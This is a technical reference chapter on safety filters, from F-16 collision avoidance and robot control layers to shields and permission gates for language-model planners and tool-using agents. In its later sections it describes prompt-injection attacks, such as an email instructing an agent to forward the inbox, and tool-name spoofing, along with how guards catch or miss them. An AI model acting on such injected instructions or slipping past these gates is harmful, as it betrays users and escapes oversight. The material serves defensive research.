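The US Air Force has used a safety filter on F-16 fighters since 2014. The pilot is the main controller, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents the pilot from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. They can happen when pilots are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious.

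In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. Around the third shout, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

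The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer, and takes over when the two meet. On the F-16, its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers can verify a single manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training, although a computer could often find a better escape route. The system returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

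Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. A fighter pilot may have good reasons to fly low, and an unwanted pull-up could ruin a mission. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably cause pilots to turn the system off, leaving them unprotected.

To define "unwanted", researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before an immediate recovery would have scraped the ground, and derived a limit of 1.5 seconds from the results. If Auto GCAS activates with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation doesn't count as a nuisance. The student's aircraft was falling at about 1,350 feet per 1.5 seconds. Pilots who need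 to fly especially low can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives them less protection.

Unlike Auto GCAS, the Large Hadron Collider's interlock errs towards false alarms, but its operators can't switch off the whole interlock just because it annoys them. When the interlock itself has a fault, it stops the beam, whereas Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Staying inactive is reasonable because the pilot is usually still flying the aircraft, but an unmanned aircraft would need another fallback.

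Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, and its *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, and the current total may be higher. Both come from organisations that built the system, but the Arizona case at least is hard to dispute, because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths of this kind. A full assessment would also need figures for missed and unnecessary activations.

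Other forces are now adopting the system. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. On 2 December, the Israeli news site Walla reported in *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) that Lockheed Martin will supply Israel's defence ministry with a system that can take control of an F-16 to prevent a crash.

### Which layer may overrule which

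Robots usually have several controllers that work at different speeds. In a delivery robot, a planner might choose a new route every few seconds, a trajectory layer might adjust the path ten times a second, and a safety layer might check the motor commands a hundred times a second. The planner sends its route to the trajectory layer, but the safety layer can block any movement that would cause a collision.

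Higher layers therefore set goals for the layers below them, and lower layers can veto commands from above. The planner may tell the robot to drive slower than the safety layer's limit, for instance past a school, but it shouldn't be able to make the robot exceed that limit. The fastest layer has the final veto because it has the newest information and may be the only one with time to react. If the planner takes three seconds to respond to a child running into the robot's path, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time.

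The safety layer must not depend on the planner. If it could brake only after the planner responded, it would be as slow as the planner, and if the planner crashed, it might not brake at all. Using the planner's list of obstacles is a less obvious form of dependence. If the planner misclassifies a child as a shadow, it plans a path through the child, and the safety layer allows that path because the child isn't on the list. The safety layer therefore needs its own sensors and software, at least for the most dangerous obstacles.

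Each layer can also have its own filter. Hobbs and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft with four filters. The top one checks which tasks the aircraft takes on, the second checks the waypoints along its route, the third checks the commands that guide it between waypoints, and the lowest keeps it stable. The second filter can catch a bad waypoint before the aircraft gets near it. Without the upper filters, the lowest one would have to correct every mistake at the last moment.

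A language model belongs at the slow end. In the designs that Du and Chan recommend, it revises the goals and limits only every few seconds or minutes, and if a call to the model fails, the fast controller keeps the last settings. This is the "hold" default from the beginning of this reference, and it has the same weakness, since a target speed that was right on the open road still applies when the robot reaches a crowd. The fast layer must be able to handle the crowd without new instructions. Du and Chan call the widespread lack of stability proofs for such combinations the field's central open problem.

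*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) tested a separate supervisory layer for AI agents that control robots. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the layer intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. Methods that only checked actions before they started intercepted about as many, but they detected none of the problems that arose during execution, while the supervisory layer detected 61.3 percent. When conditions drifted during an action, the layer reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100 to 22.2 percent. A supervisor should therefore keep monitoring an action after approving it, but the system also needs a fast safety layer underneath, because the robot still carried on unsafely in more than a fifth of the drift cases.

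A slower layer can sometimes override the fastest one. An F-16 pilot can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery, because the pilot may see that the terrain data is wrong. This works because an unconscious pilot won't interrupt the recovery. A planner might well interrupt it when malfunctioning, so a planner shouldn't have the same authority.

### How safety filters fail

A filter can detect the danger correctly and still act too late. If the car's filter checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need another 0.3 seconds to respond, the car may travel eight metres before it starts to slow. The filter then has to trigger 41.3 metres from the wall instead of 33.3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, requires enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays. Designers should measure the whole delay, from the sensor to the brakes, and add the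 distance covered in that time to the trigger distance. They can't add much more than that, because triggering too early causes nuisance activations, which lead people to turn filters off.

Filters that switch between controllers can also switch too often. Suppose the main controller flies the drone towards the fence at 1 metre per second, and the fallback backs it away at the same speed. At the edge, the two may take turns every tenth of a second, so the drone shakes in place. This "chatter" wears out motors and is unpleasant for passengers. The usual remedy is hysteresis, where the main controller gets control back only once the machine is well inside the safe region. If the drone has to back away by a metre first, it changes direction about once a second, which is easier on the motors, but it still makes no progress. A latched filter keeps control until a separate release condition holds,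 such as a person confirming that the problem is gone. Minimal correction avoids most chatter because its output changes gradually.

However, a smooth filter can leave a robot stuck. If the drone's destination lies directly behind the fence, the filter lets it approach more and more slowly. After ten seconds it is about a centimetre from the fence and has almost stopped. It is safe, but its main controller will keep commanding it forward until the battery runs low. The filter can't solve this because it only selects the safe command closest to the one it received, and flying around the fence would mean moving away from the goal first. The planner has to detect the lack of progress and choose another route or goal.

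Robots also freeze when their filters assume the worst about everyone around them. Hsu and colleagues mention prototype driverless cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. A filter can assume less extreme behaviour, based on traffic rules or observations of the other drivers. But it then generally loses its guarantee, because a driver may do something the filter has ruled out.

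Zheng and colleagues describe another remedy for when the car doesn't know what another driver will do. If a neighbouring car might cut in, a cautious filter that waits for evidence may end up braking hard. A branching planner prepares one plan in case the other car cuts in and one in case it doesn't, and both begin with the same few seconds of driving. The car can follow this shared start and choose a plan once the other driver's intention is clear. A safety filter can still check the planner's commands.

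Sometimes no admissible action exists. When the car is 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, it can't brake as hard as the barrier condition requires, so the quadratic program has no solution. If the software reports an error and sends nothing, the car hits the wall at full speed. Braking as hard as possible would make the crash much less severe, so the designer should specify a best-effort action for this case. A predictive filter can use its stored plan if the plan is still valid.

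The admissible set can also be empty because two rules conflict, for example when an aircraft can avoid a hill only by entering a no-fly zone. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft avoids the hill and violates the zone. Another design handles both dangers together and may find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop.

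A fallback can fail because nobody has tried it from the state in which the filter uses it. Cruise's pullover was a sensible fallback for a car in a traffic lane, but not for a car with a person underneath. Engineers tend to test recoveries from ordinary states, such as level flight, although filters use them from extreme ones. They should also test at the edges of the recoverable region and prevent the filter from using the fallback where it wouldn't work. For example, Auto GCAS must not start its manoeuvre when the aircraft is flying too slowly, and it must alert the pilot when this happens. It also stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident. Simulating the fallback from the current state in every cycle helps too, but it can't reveal a danger that the model leaves out.

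The last problem arises when the filter works correctly but doesn't report its interventions to the planner. If the planner commands a left turn and the filter keeps the robot going straight, the planner may compute its next commands as if the robot had turned. If it detects that the robot didn't turn, it may repeat the command. A planner that learns from experience may also attribute the result of the filter's action to its own command. The filter should therefore report both the action it applied and the reason it intervened.

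A planner can also predict the filter's interventions and avoid triggering them. Hsu and colleagues describe an experiment in which such a planner gently steered its car in response to a radio-controlled car edging towards it. In another project, researchers included the safety value function in a learning controller's reward, and the filter intervened less often. These approaches make it somewhat less convenient to design the planner and filter separately, because a change to the filter can require a change to the planner. But the filter's guarantee should never depend on the planner's behavior, so that a planner that predicts the filter wrongly wastes time without endangering anyone.

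## Action rules for robots directed by language models

A household robot must choose how fast to move and whether to turn on the stove, open the fridge or leave the room. A filter can reduce the speed slightly, but the other choices are discrete, so it can't adjust them by degrees. Developers now often let a language model choose the steps, because it can turn a request like "make some soup" into a plan. The robot then needs rules that determine which steps are admissible in each situation. Control engineers developed the theory behind such rules decades before language models could plan.

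### Events that a supervisor cannot prevent

In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham survey the theory they founded for systems that change in sudden steps at unpredictable times. A supervisor observes the events so far and decides which may happen next. It can disable controllable events, such as the robot turning on the stove, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a door locking itself. *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata* (2025) loosely identifies controllable events with a system's actuators and uncontrollable ones with its sensors.

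Because of uncontrollable events, some rules are impossible to enforce. Write $L(G)$ for the sequences of events that can occur without a supervisor, $K$ for those that satisfy the rule, $\overline{K}$ for all beginnings of sequences in $K$, and $E_{uc}$ for the uncontrollable events. The rule is controllable if

$$s \in \overline{K},\quad e \in E_{uc},\quad se \in L(G) \;\Rightarrow\; se \in \overline{K}$$

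An uncontrollable event must never turn an allowed history into a forbidden one. The rule "The stove must never be on while the robot is out of the kitchen" fails this test in a home where a person can turn on the stove at any time. "The robot must never leave the kitchen with the stove on" passes, because the supervisor can always stop the robot from leaving.

The supervisor also needs enough information. According to *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026), a supervisor that produces exactly the allowed behaviour exists if and only if the rule is both controllable and observable. Roughly, a rule is observable if the same decision is right for any two histories that look the same to the supervisor. If the robot can't tell whether the stove is on, no single decision about leaving is right in both cases. The supervisor then has to enforce a stricter rule,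 such as no leaving until the robot has checked the stove.

A supervisor that disabled every controllable event would be safe but useless, so the theory adds a second requirement, nonblocking, which requires that the system can still finish the task from every state it can reach. *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) treats controllability as the safety requirement and nonblocking as the liveness requirement. Nonblocking guarantees only that the robot can still finish, so a robot that could finish but never moves doesn't violate it. Among the supervisors that meet both requirements, one is the least restrictive, for the same reason that the car has a single largest safe set.

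### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) applies a related calculation to learning agents. Its "shield" is a safety filter for discrete actions. A program translates a rule from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, into an automaton that tracks whether the rule still holds. The program then combines the automaton with a model of the environment and works out which actions in each combined state can't lead to a violation later.

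For the home robot that must never leave the kitchen with the stove on, the rule in temporal logic is

$$\Box\,(\text{leave} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{on})$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". The automaton has three states:

| Current state | Stove turned on | Stove turned off | Robot leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Off | Off |
| On | On | Off | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

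The forbidden transition is leaving in the state "On". A guard that used only this table would block that transition and allow everything else.

But the table leaves out the door. Suppose the kitchen door locks itself at some point in the evening and stays locked until morning. It beeps first, which gives the robot time for one more action. The owner needs medicine during the night, so the robot has to be able to get out. If the stove is on when the door beeps, the robot can turn it off and be trapped, or leave with the stove on and break the rule. The supervisor can't disable the lock, so it must forbid turning on the stove while the beep could still come, even though turning on a stove breaks no rule.

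| Robot in the kitchen | Door never locks | Door can lock, no beep yet | Door has beeped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove off | wait, turn on, leave | wait, leave | leave |
| Stove on | wait, turn off | turn off | no action works |

If the beep came two actions before the lock, the robot could turn off the stove and then leave, so the shield would let it cook. The situation in the last cell can still occur if a person turns on the stove after the beep, so the designer has to choose a best-effort action for it.

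For a larger home, a computer works backwards from the bad states. It starts with the set $W_0$ of states in which the robot has broken no rule and isn't trapped, and then repeats

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{for some } a,\ f(s,a,e) \in W_k \text{ for every possible } e \,\}$$

where $e$ is whatever the environment does after the robot's action $a$. In the example, the first round removes the state "stove on, door has beeped", and then nothing else changes. The admissible actions are those that lead to a surviving state whatever $e$ is. With finitely many states the calculation always ends, but the number of states grows as quickly as the grids in reachability do. A home with ten rooms and 20 appliances that are either on or off already has about ten million.

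After the beep, the shield also rules out waiting. A classical supervisor couldn't enforce this, because it can only disable events, and a robot that does nothing produces no event to disable. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) lets the supervisor force certain events to happen before an uncontrollable one. In the kitchen, the supervisor could force "leave" before "lock". The paper proves that a least restrictive supervisor still exists and gives an algorithm for computing it.

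### Masking, replacing and projecting

Once a shield has the list of allowed actions, it can apply the list in several ways. A mask removes the forbidden actions before the planner chooses. If the planner assigns each action a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ given the history $h$, the mask rescales the probabilities of the actions in the admissible set $A(s)$ and sets the rest to zero:

$$\pi'(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\sum_{b \in A(s)} \pi(b \mid h)} \qquad \text{for } a \in A(s)$$

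Suppose the stove is on and the planner gives "leave" a probability of 90 percent, "turn off" 6 percent and "wait" 4 percent. The mask removes "leave", which raises "turn off" to 60 percent and "wait" to 40 percent. The robot won't break the rule, but it may wait for a while because the planner isn't told why "leave" was removed.

A shield can also let the planner propose an action and, if that action is forbidden, substitute another, such as turning off the stove instead of leaving. This works with any planner, including one whose probabilities the shield can't access, but somebody has to specify the replacements in advance.

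Projection applies minimal correction to discrete actions, so it requires a measure of distance between them. It isn't obvious whether "wait" or "turn off" is nearer to "leave". Comparing whole plans makes more sense. If the original plan is to leave and fetch the medicine, turning off the stove first adds one step and keeps the rest, while waiting in the kitchen abandons the plan.

### Guards for language model planners

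*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) puts an automaton between a language model and a robot. People state rules in English, such as "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it", and a language model translates them into temporal logic. Experts then check the formulas. During the task, the system blocks any action that would break a rule or make it impossible to satisfy the rules later. A language model then explains the violation, and the planner uses the explanation to choose again.

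Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulated home, with one to five rules per task. Some rules concerned only the order in which the robot could enter rooms, and others involved objects.

| Planner | Room rules: safe | Room rules: successful | Object rules: safe | Object rules: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
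| Automaton, unchecked translation | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Automaton, expert-checked translation | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The planner was a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so the first two rows are now mostly of historical interest. The last two are more informative because they used the same enforcement with different translations of the rules. Mistranslated rules let some violations through and blocked actions that the robot needed, which lowered its success rate. The perfect safety score was partly due to the simulator, which gave the guard the true location and state of every object.

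The same group also ran the system on a four-legged Spot robot, with up to ten rules per task. When some rules contradicted the task, the guarded robot aborted the task without entering an unsafe state. Planners that had the rules only in their prompts attempted the task anyway and broke the rules.

SELP, another planner from 2024, applies the automaton while the model is still writing its plan. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. SELP uses constrained decoding, which masks the tokens that would lead to a forbidden step. The masking has to account for later tokens, because if every room is forbidden, the model must not begin a step with "go to the". SELP also translates each command into a formula several times and keeps the formula that most of the translations agree on. This voting removes occasional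 mistakes, but not a misreading that most of the translations share.

General rules such as "don't block exits" are harder to translate, since their meaning depends on the building. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, gives a second language model the designer's safety rules, a description of the robot and a map of nearby rooms and objects. The model then writes specific temporal-logic rules for that place. If the map shows a hallway, for example, the model can turn the rule about exits into a ban on blocking that hallway. It never receives the user's request, so a malicious request can't influence the rules it writes. A synthesis program then looks for a plan that satisfies these rules and otherwise follows the proposed plan as closely as possible, which amounts to projecting the whole plan. When people tried to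 misuse the robot in experiments, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent, without making it worse at safe tasks.

A rule about a rug or a wet floor applies to a region of space, so a robot that moves continuously needs a reachability calculation to obey it. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that users can extend while the robot is moving. When a user tells the robot to avoid the area surrounded by caution tape, a vision-language model finds the tape in the camera image and draws a box around it. The robot uses depth measurements to project the box onto the floor and adds this area to its failure set. It then recomputes the value function, starting from the old one to save time, and the filter replaces any command that would make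 entering the area unavoidable.

In one simulation, the update took three seconds. When the command came too late, the robot entered part of the forbidden area, and the filter steered it out as fast as possible. The filter was still necessary, because when Santos and colleagues gave the same information to a planner without one, the robot drove through the forbidden area or collided with something. On a real robot, obeying the caution tape lengthened the trip from about 18 to 26 seconds.

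### Rules that the model fills in

Newer models still break rules that their prompts state correctly. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. In some tasks, the agent must select the thermometer before the object it will measure, and the wrong order can end the task immediately. With DeepSeek-V4-flash as the planner, agents broke such rules in 70 percent of episodes, whether or not the prompt included the correct rule.

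MetaAct turns past failures into enforceable rules. The language model reads records of failed and successful attempts, then fills in a form. It picks one of six rule types, such as "do A before B" or "don't repeat an action that changed nothing", and chooses the details from a fixed menu. A fixed compiler converts the form into a guard, so the model never writes the guard's code. This limits the mistakes the model can make, but also prevents MetaAct from expressing rules outside the six types.

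Before the guard is used, a program replays it on the recorded attempts. The guard must block at least one action in at least 30 percent of the failed attempts. It may block at most 15 percent of the actions that had an effect in the successful and better-scoring failed attempts, and its block rate in successful attempts alone may be at most 10 percent. If it misses these targets, the model receives examples of its errors and revises the form, for up to three rounds in total. The model needs successful attempts as well as failures. In an early experiment where it received only failures, its guard interfered with 61.4 percent of the successful attempts.

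The guards reduced violations from 70 percent of episodes to zero in ScienceWorld, and from 40 to 1 percent in WebShop, a simulated online shop. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Zhao and colleagues checked for violations with the same guards, which were unlikely to find actions they had already blocked. Task scores, which are more informative, rose by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop, so the rules must have prevented some real mistakes. Agents still completed only 36.7 percent of the ScienceWorld tasks, though no other method in the comparison did better. MetaAct produced usable rules for only ten of the 30 task types.

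Zhao and colleagues also separated the effect of blocking an action from that of explaining the rule. With GPT-4.1-mini as the planner, returning a message after each violation raised the ScienceWorld score by 5.65 points but didn't stop the violations. Using both a mask and a message raised the score by 8.63 points and stopped the violations. With the message alone, planners that read the exact rule after a violation and got two more tries corrected themselves in only 35.1 percent of cases in ScienceWorld and 88.1 percent in WebShop. It therefore makes sense to use the mask for compliance and the message to help the planner find a useful alternative.

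Rules can also accumulate until they block too many actions. When Zhao and colleagues combined many accepted rules whose scopes overlapped, the share of blocked actions rose from 35 to 51 percent. Each rule had passed its own replay test, so a designer should also test the rules together.

### Actions that stay available when the gate fails

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes different responses for ordinary and emergency actions when a guard crashes, loses its network connection or receives outdated information. In this design, a human operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, rooms and limits. One gate checks every proposed action against the mission, and a separate gate checks whether it is physically safe. The robot acts only if the action passes both checks. The planner can use information from a printed notice that the robot's camera reads,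 but the notice can't change the signed destination.

Ordinary actions fail closed, meaning that the gate rejects them if the mission has expired, the robot's state information is stale or the checking program reports an error. If the gate itself crashes, the controller must not carry out the planner's unchecked command. Rejecting every action could leave a robot pressing against someone, so a separate policy keeps a small set of emergency actions authorised. For this set, Chepuri and Srivastava suggest stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help.

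This set wouldn't be enough for the home robot. If the gate failed while the robot stood next to a lit stove, it would reject turning off the stove because that is an ordinary action. Returning to a safe position in the hall would break the stove rule. The designer should add "turn off the stove" to the emergency set and allow the return only when the stove is off. The emergency policy also needs its own access to the stove's sensor, or it could fail together with the gate. The emergency set should stay small because a malfunctioning planner can request these actions too.

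In an early test of *AuthGuard-R*, the designers forgot to include such a condition in the mission policy. They intended the robot to return to its base only when its battery was low. Without that condition, the gate correctly applied the policy and let the robot return when its battery was not low. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that their proofs guarantee that the gate enforces the signed policy, not that the policy is sensible.

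### When the enforced rule is wrong

In all these systems, a guard can enforce a rule perfectly and the robot can still do what the rule's author wanted to prevent, because the rule was mistranslated or the robot misperceived its surroundings.

Mistranslations are easy to overlook because the wrong formula is usually syntactically valid. For the stove, a model might write $\Diamond\,\neg\,\text{on}$, where $\Diamond$ means "at some point". The robot could then leave with the stove on and return an hour later to turn it off without ever breaking the rule.

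*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and identifies translation as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. The review cautions that further studies are likely to change most of the field's figures substantially. A planning problem also usually takes longer to describe than a single safety rule, so the error rate for short rules may be much lower. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, for example, unchecked translations led to violations in 16 percent of the runs with room rules and 6 percent of those with object rules.

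Small error rates add up when a robot has many rules. If a model translates each rule correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that ten rules are all correct is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. Yang and colleagues found that having experts check the formulas helps, but few households have access to an expert in temporal logic. A system could instead show the owner short examples, such as "the robot leaves, and the stove is still on", and ask whether this should be allowed. The formula $\Diamond\,\neg\,\text{on}$ would allow it, so if the owner said no, the mistake would be detected.

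Perception can be wrong even if the translation is right. Santos and colleagues measured how the wording of a command changed the forbidden area that their robot inferred around a home gym. With "floormat and weights", the area was 0.83 times its true size, so at least 17 percent of the real area was unprotected. With "exercise station", it was 4.04 times the true size and covered most of the room. The filter would enforce either area equally strictly. It also never removes areas, so an area marked by mistake stays forbidden.

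Suppose the robot's camera misses a lit burner 2 percent of the time, and three times a day the planner tells the robot to leave while the stove is on. The shield would then let the robot leave with the stove on about 22 times a year. A designer can reduce this risk by using the permit logic of industrial robots, which would treat the stove as on unless a sensor in the knob confirms that it is off.

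Finally, a guard can enforce only the rules that someone has written. *SafeMind* (2025) tested seven models on pictures of household scenes, including one where the instruction is to turn on a microwave and the picture shows a cat inside. When only the picture revealed the danger, the models planned safely in 9.5 to 29.1 percent of cases. When the instructions stated the safety rule, they planned safely in 58.7 to 90.7 percent. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are now old, and newer ones may detect more dangers.

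*SafeMind* also gave an agent built on GPT-4o a library of 300 written safety rules and several stages of checking. The agent planned safely in 72.8 percent of the cases with a hidden danger, compared with 42.2 percent for the best of five other agent designs. The rules came from other tasks in the same benchmark, so they probably covered the benchmark's dangers better than they would cover those of an unfamiliar home.

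## Checking an agent's tool calls before they run

In one respect, a software agent is easier to supervise than a household robot. It can affect the world only through tool calls, and each call has a fixed form: a tool name and a list of arguments, such as `transfer(to="Bob", amount=100)`. A gate is a program that checks each call before it runs. It can read what the agent is about to do from the call itself, without a camera.

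### One call's path through a gate

Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, describes a gate for agents that work on a developer's own computer. Suppose the developer asks for a clean-up, and the agent proposes the command `rm -rf /tmp/test`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The call then passes through five steps:

1. The gate intercepts the proposal before the operating system receives it.
2. It parses the proposal into the kind of action, the command and the files affected.
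3. It looks up the rules in its policy that match.
4. It decides. AgentWall can allow the call, deny it or ask the developer. Some other gates can also replace it, for example with a command that moves the folder to the recycle bin.
5. If the gate or the developer has approved the call, the gate runs it. It logs the proposal, the decision and the outcome.

Aravind tested AgentWall on 14 calls, and it made the expected decision on 13. The exception was the deletion of `/tmp/test`, which it denied without asking the developer. The policy forbids `rm -rf /`, which would wipe the whole disk, and the gate compared only the beginning of the command with that rule. This mistake was harmless, but text matching can also let harmful commands through. A rule that matches `rm -rf` doesn't catch `find /tmp/test -delete`, which deletes the same files. The checks took 0.2 milliseconds on average, so they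 hardly slow an agent down.

### AgentSpec: triggers and responses

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In its example, a user often asks an agent to send money to her son Bob. A proposed transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. Transfers to her son go through without delay, while a transfer to a new colleague also called Bob needs confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the language model re-examine its plan. Re-examination is the weakest response because it relies on the model that made the mistake.

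In the main test, an agent received 30 risky programming requests in each of 25 categories. It tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. They flagged 91 percent when two categories were excluded because the code did not contain the requested fault. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, or about one in six. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the rules would probably perform worse on unfamiliar code. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules after being given a tenth of the cases, they caught 87 percent of the risky code in the rest.

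### Progent: permissions that can shrink by themselves

AgentSpec allows a call unless a rule forbids it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks every call that no rule allows. It is designed mainly to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Each Progent rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids matching calls. If a call matches both kinds of rule, Progent blocks it. When Progent blocks a call, it can end the run, ask the user or return an error message to the agent.

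No fixed list of permissions suits every task, so a language model writes a new policy for each one and updates it as the agent learns more. Suppose the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's latest email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes to allow reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes to allow posts only to that user.

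Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, checks this for every possible argument. Restricting the Slack recipient passes the check, but adding the Slack tool fails and needs approval. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the policy model adds permission to send email as a result, that change needs approval too. The solver can't distinguish the useful expansion from the malicious one because both come from text in an email, so somebody has to make that distinction.

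Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants for banking, chat, travel and office work encounter hidden instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even though the test setup approved every policy expansion automatically. The first policy alone cut the share to 2.5 percent, so most of the protection came from a policy the model wrote before reading anything an attacker could have altered. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so reviewing them would not take much work. On the ASB benchmark, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

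*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong, and that attacks on the agent's text output remain possible. An agent barred from emailing a password could still include it in its answer. The gate also needs every effect on the world to pass through it, a requirement called complete mediation. Progent can run as a separate proxy server without changes to the agent, but the proxy never receives calls to tools built into the agent. To cover those, developers have to add Progent to the agent's code.

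### AGENT-C: rules about order

Whether a tool call is acceptable can depend on what happened before it. Looking up a customer's order, for example, is a privacy breach unless the customer has identified herself. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, whose rules can require one call to come before or after another, or require a whole sequence of calls. The rule for this example requires that the agent has already successfully looked up the customer's identity and that the order belongs to the same customer.

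AGENT-C adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, it rejects the call while the model is still generating output. If it can access the model's token probabilities, it deletes the rejected call and has the model continue differently, much like the constrained decoding that SELP uses for robots. With commercial models that don't provide these probabilities, it has to prompt the model again from the start.

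Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. These are the results for the 115 shop tasks with Qwen3-32B, an open model. DynaGuard, the fourth entry, uses a second language model to check whether each call complies with the policy.

| Guard | No rule broken | Task completed and no rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| AGENT-C | 100% | 53.3% |
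| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |

The 100 percent is roughly what the design should produce, since the solver must approve every call before it runs. The second column is more informative because it shows that the agent often found an acceptable way to finish. The comparison with AgentSpec calls for some caution because Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's creators might have written better ones. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than AGENT-C in the second column, with 38.7 percent against 35.8 percent.

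AGENT-C also helped stronger models. In 17 shop conversations where a simulated customer tried to get around the rules, an unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 13 and completed the harmful request in 5. With AGENT-C, it did neither. In one conversation, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, so AGENT-C checked the shop's records and refused. But the formal rule is looser than the policy because it accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier. Other shop software has to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

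AGENT-C is slower than a simple lookup. With Qwen3-32B, tasks took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard.

| | AgentSpec | Progent | AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of a rule | trigger, check, response | tool, conditions on arguments, allow or forbid | order of calls, with conditions on arguments, results and stored data |
| Call that no rule mentions | runs | blocked | runs |
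| Main test | risky code | hidden instructions | customer service |
| Main result | flagged 91% of risky code | successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | no rule broken |

### ProbGuard: acting before the last step

These gates usually intervene at the last step before a violation, which may be too late to do anything useful. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2025) try to look further ahead by learning from recorded runs how an agent tends to behave.

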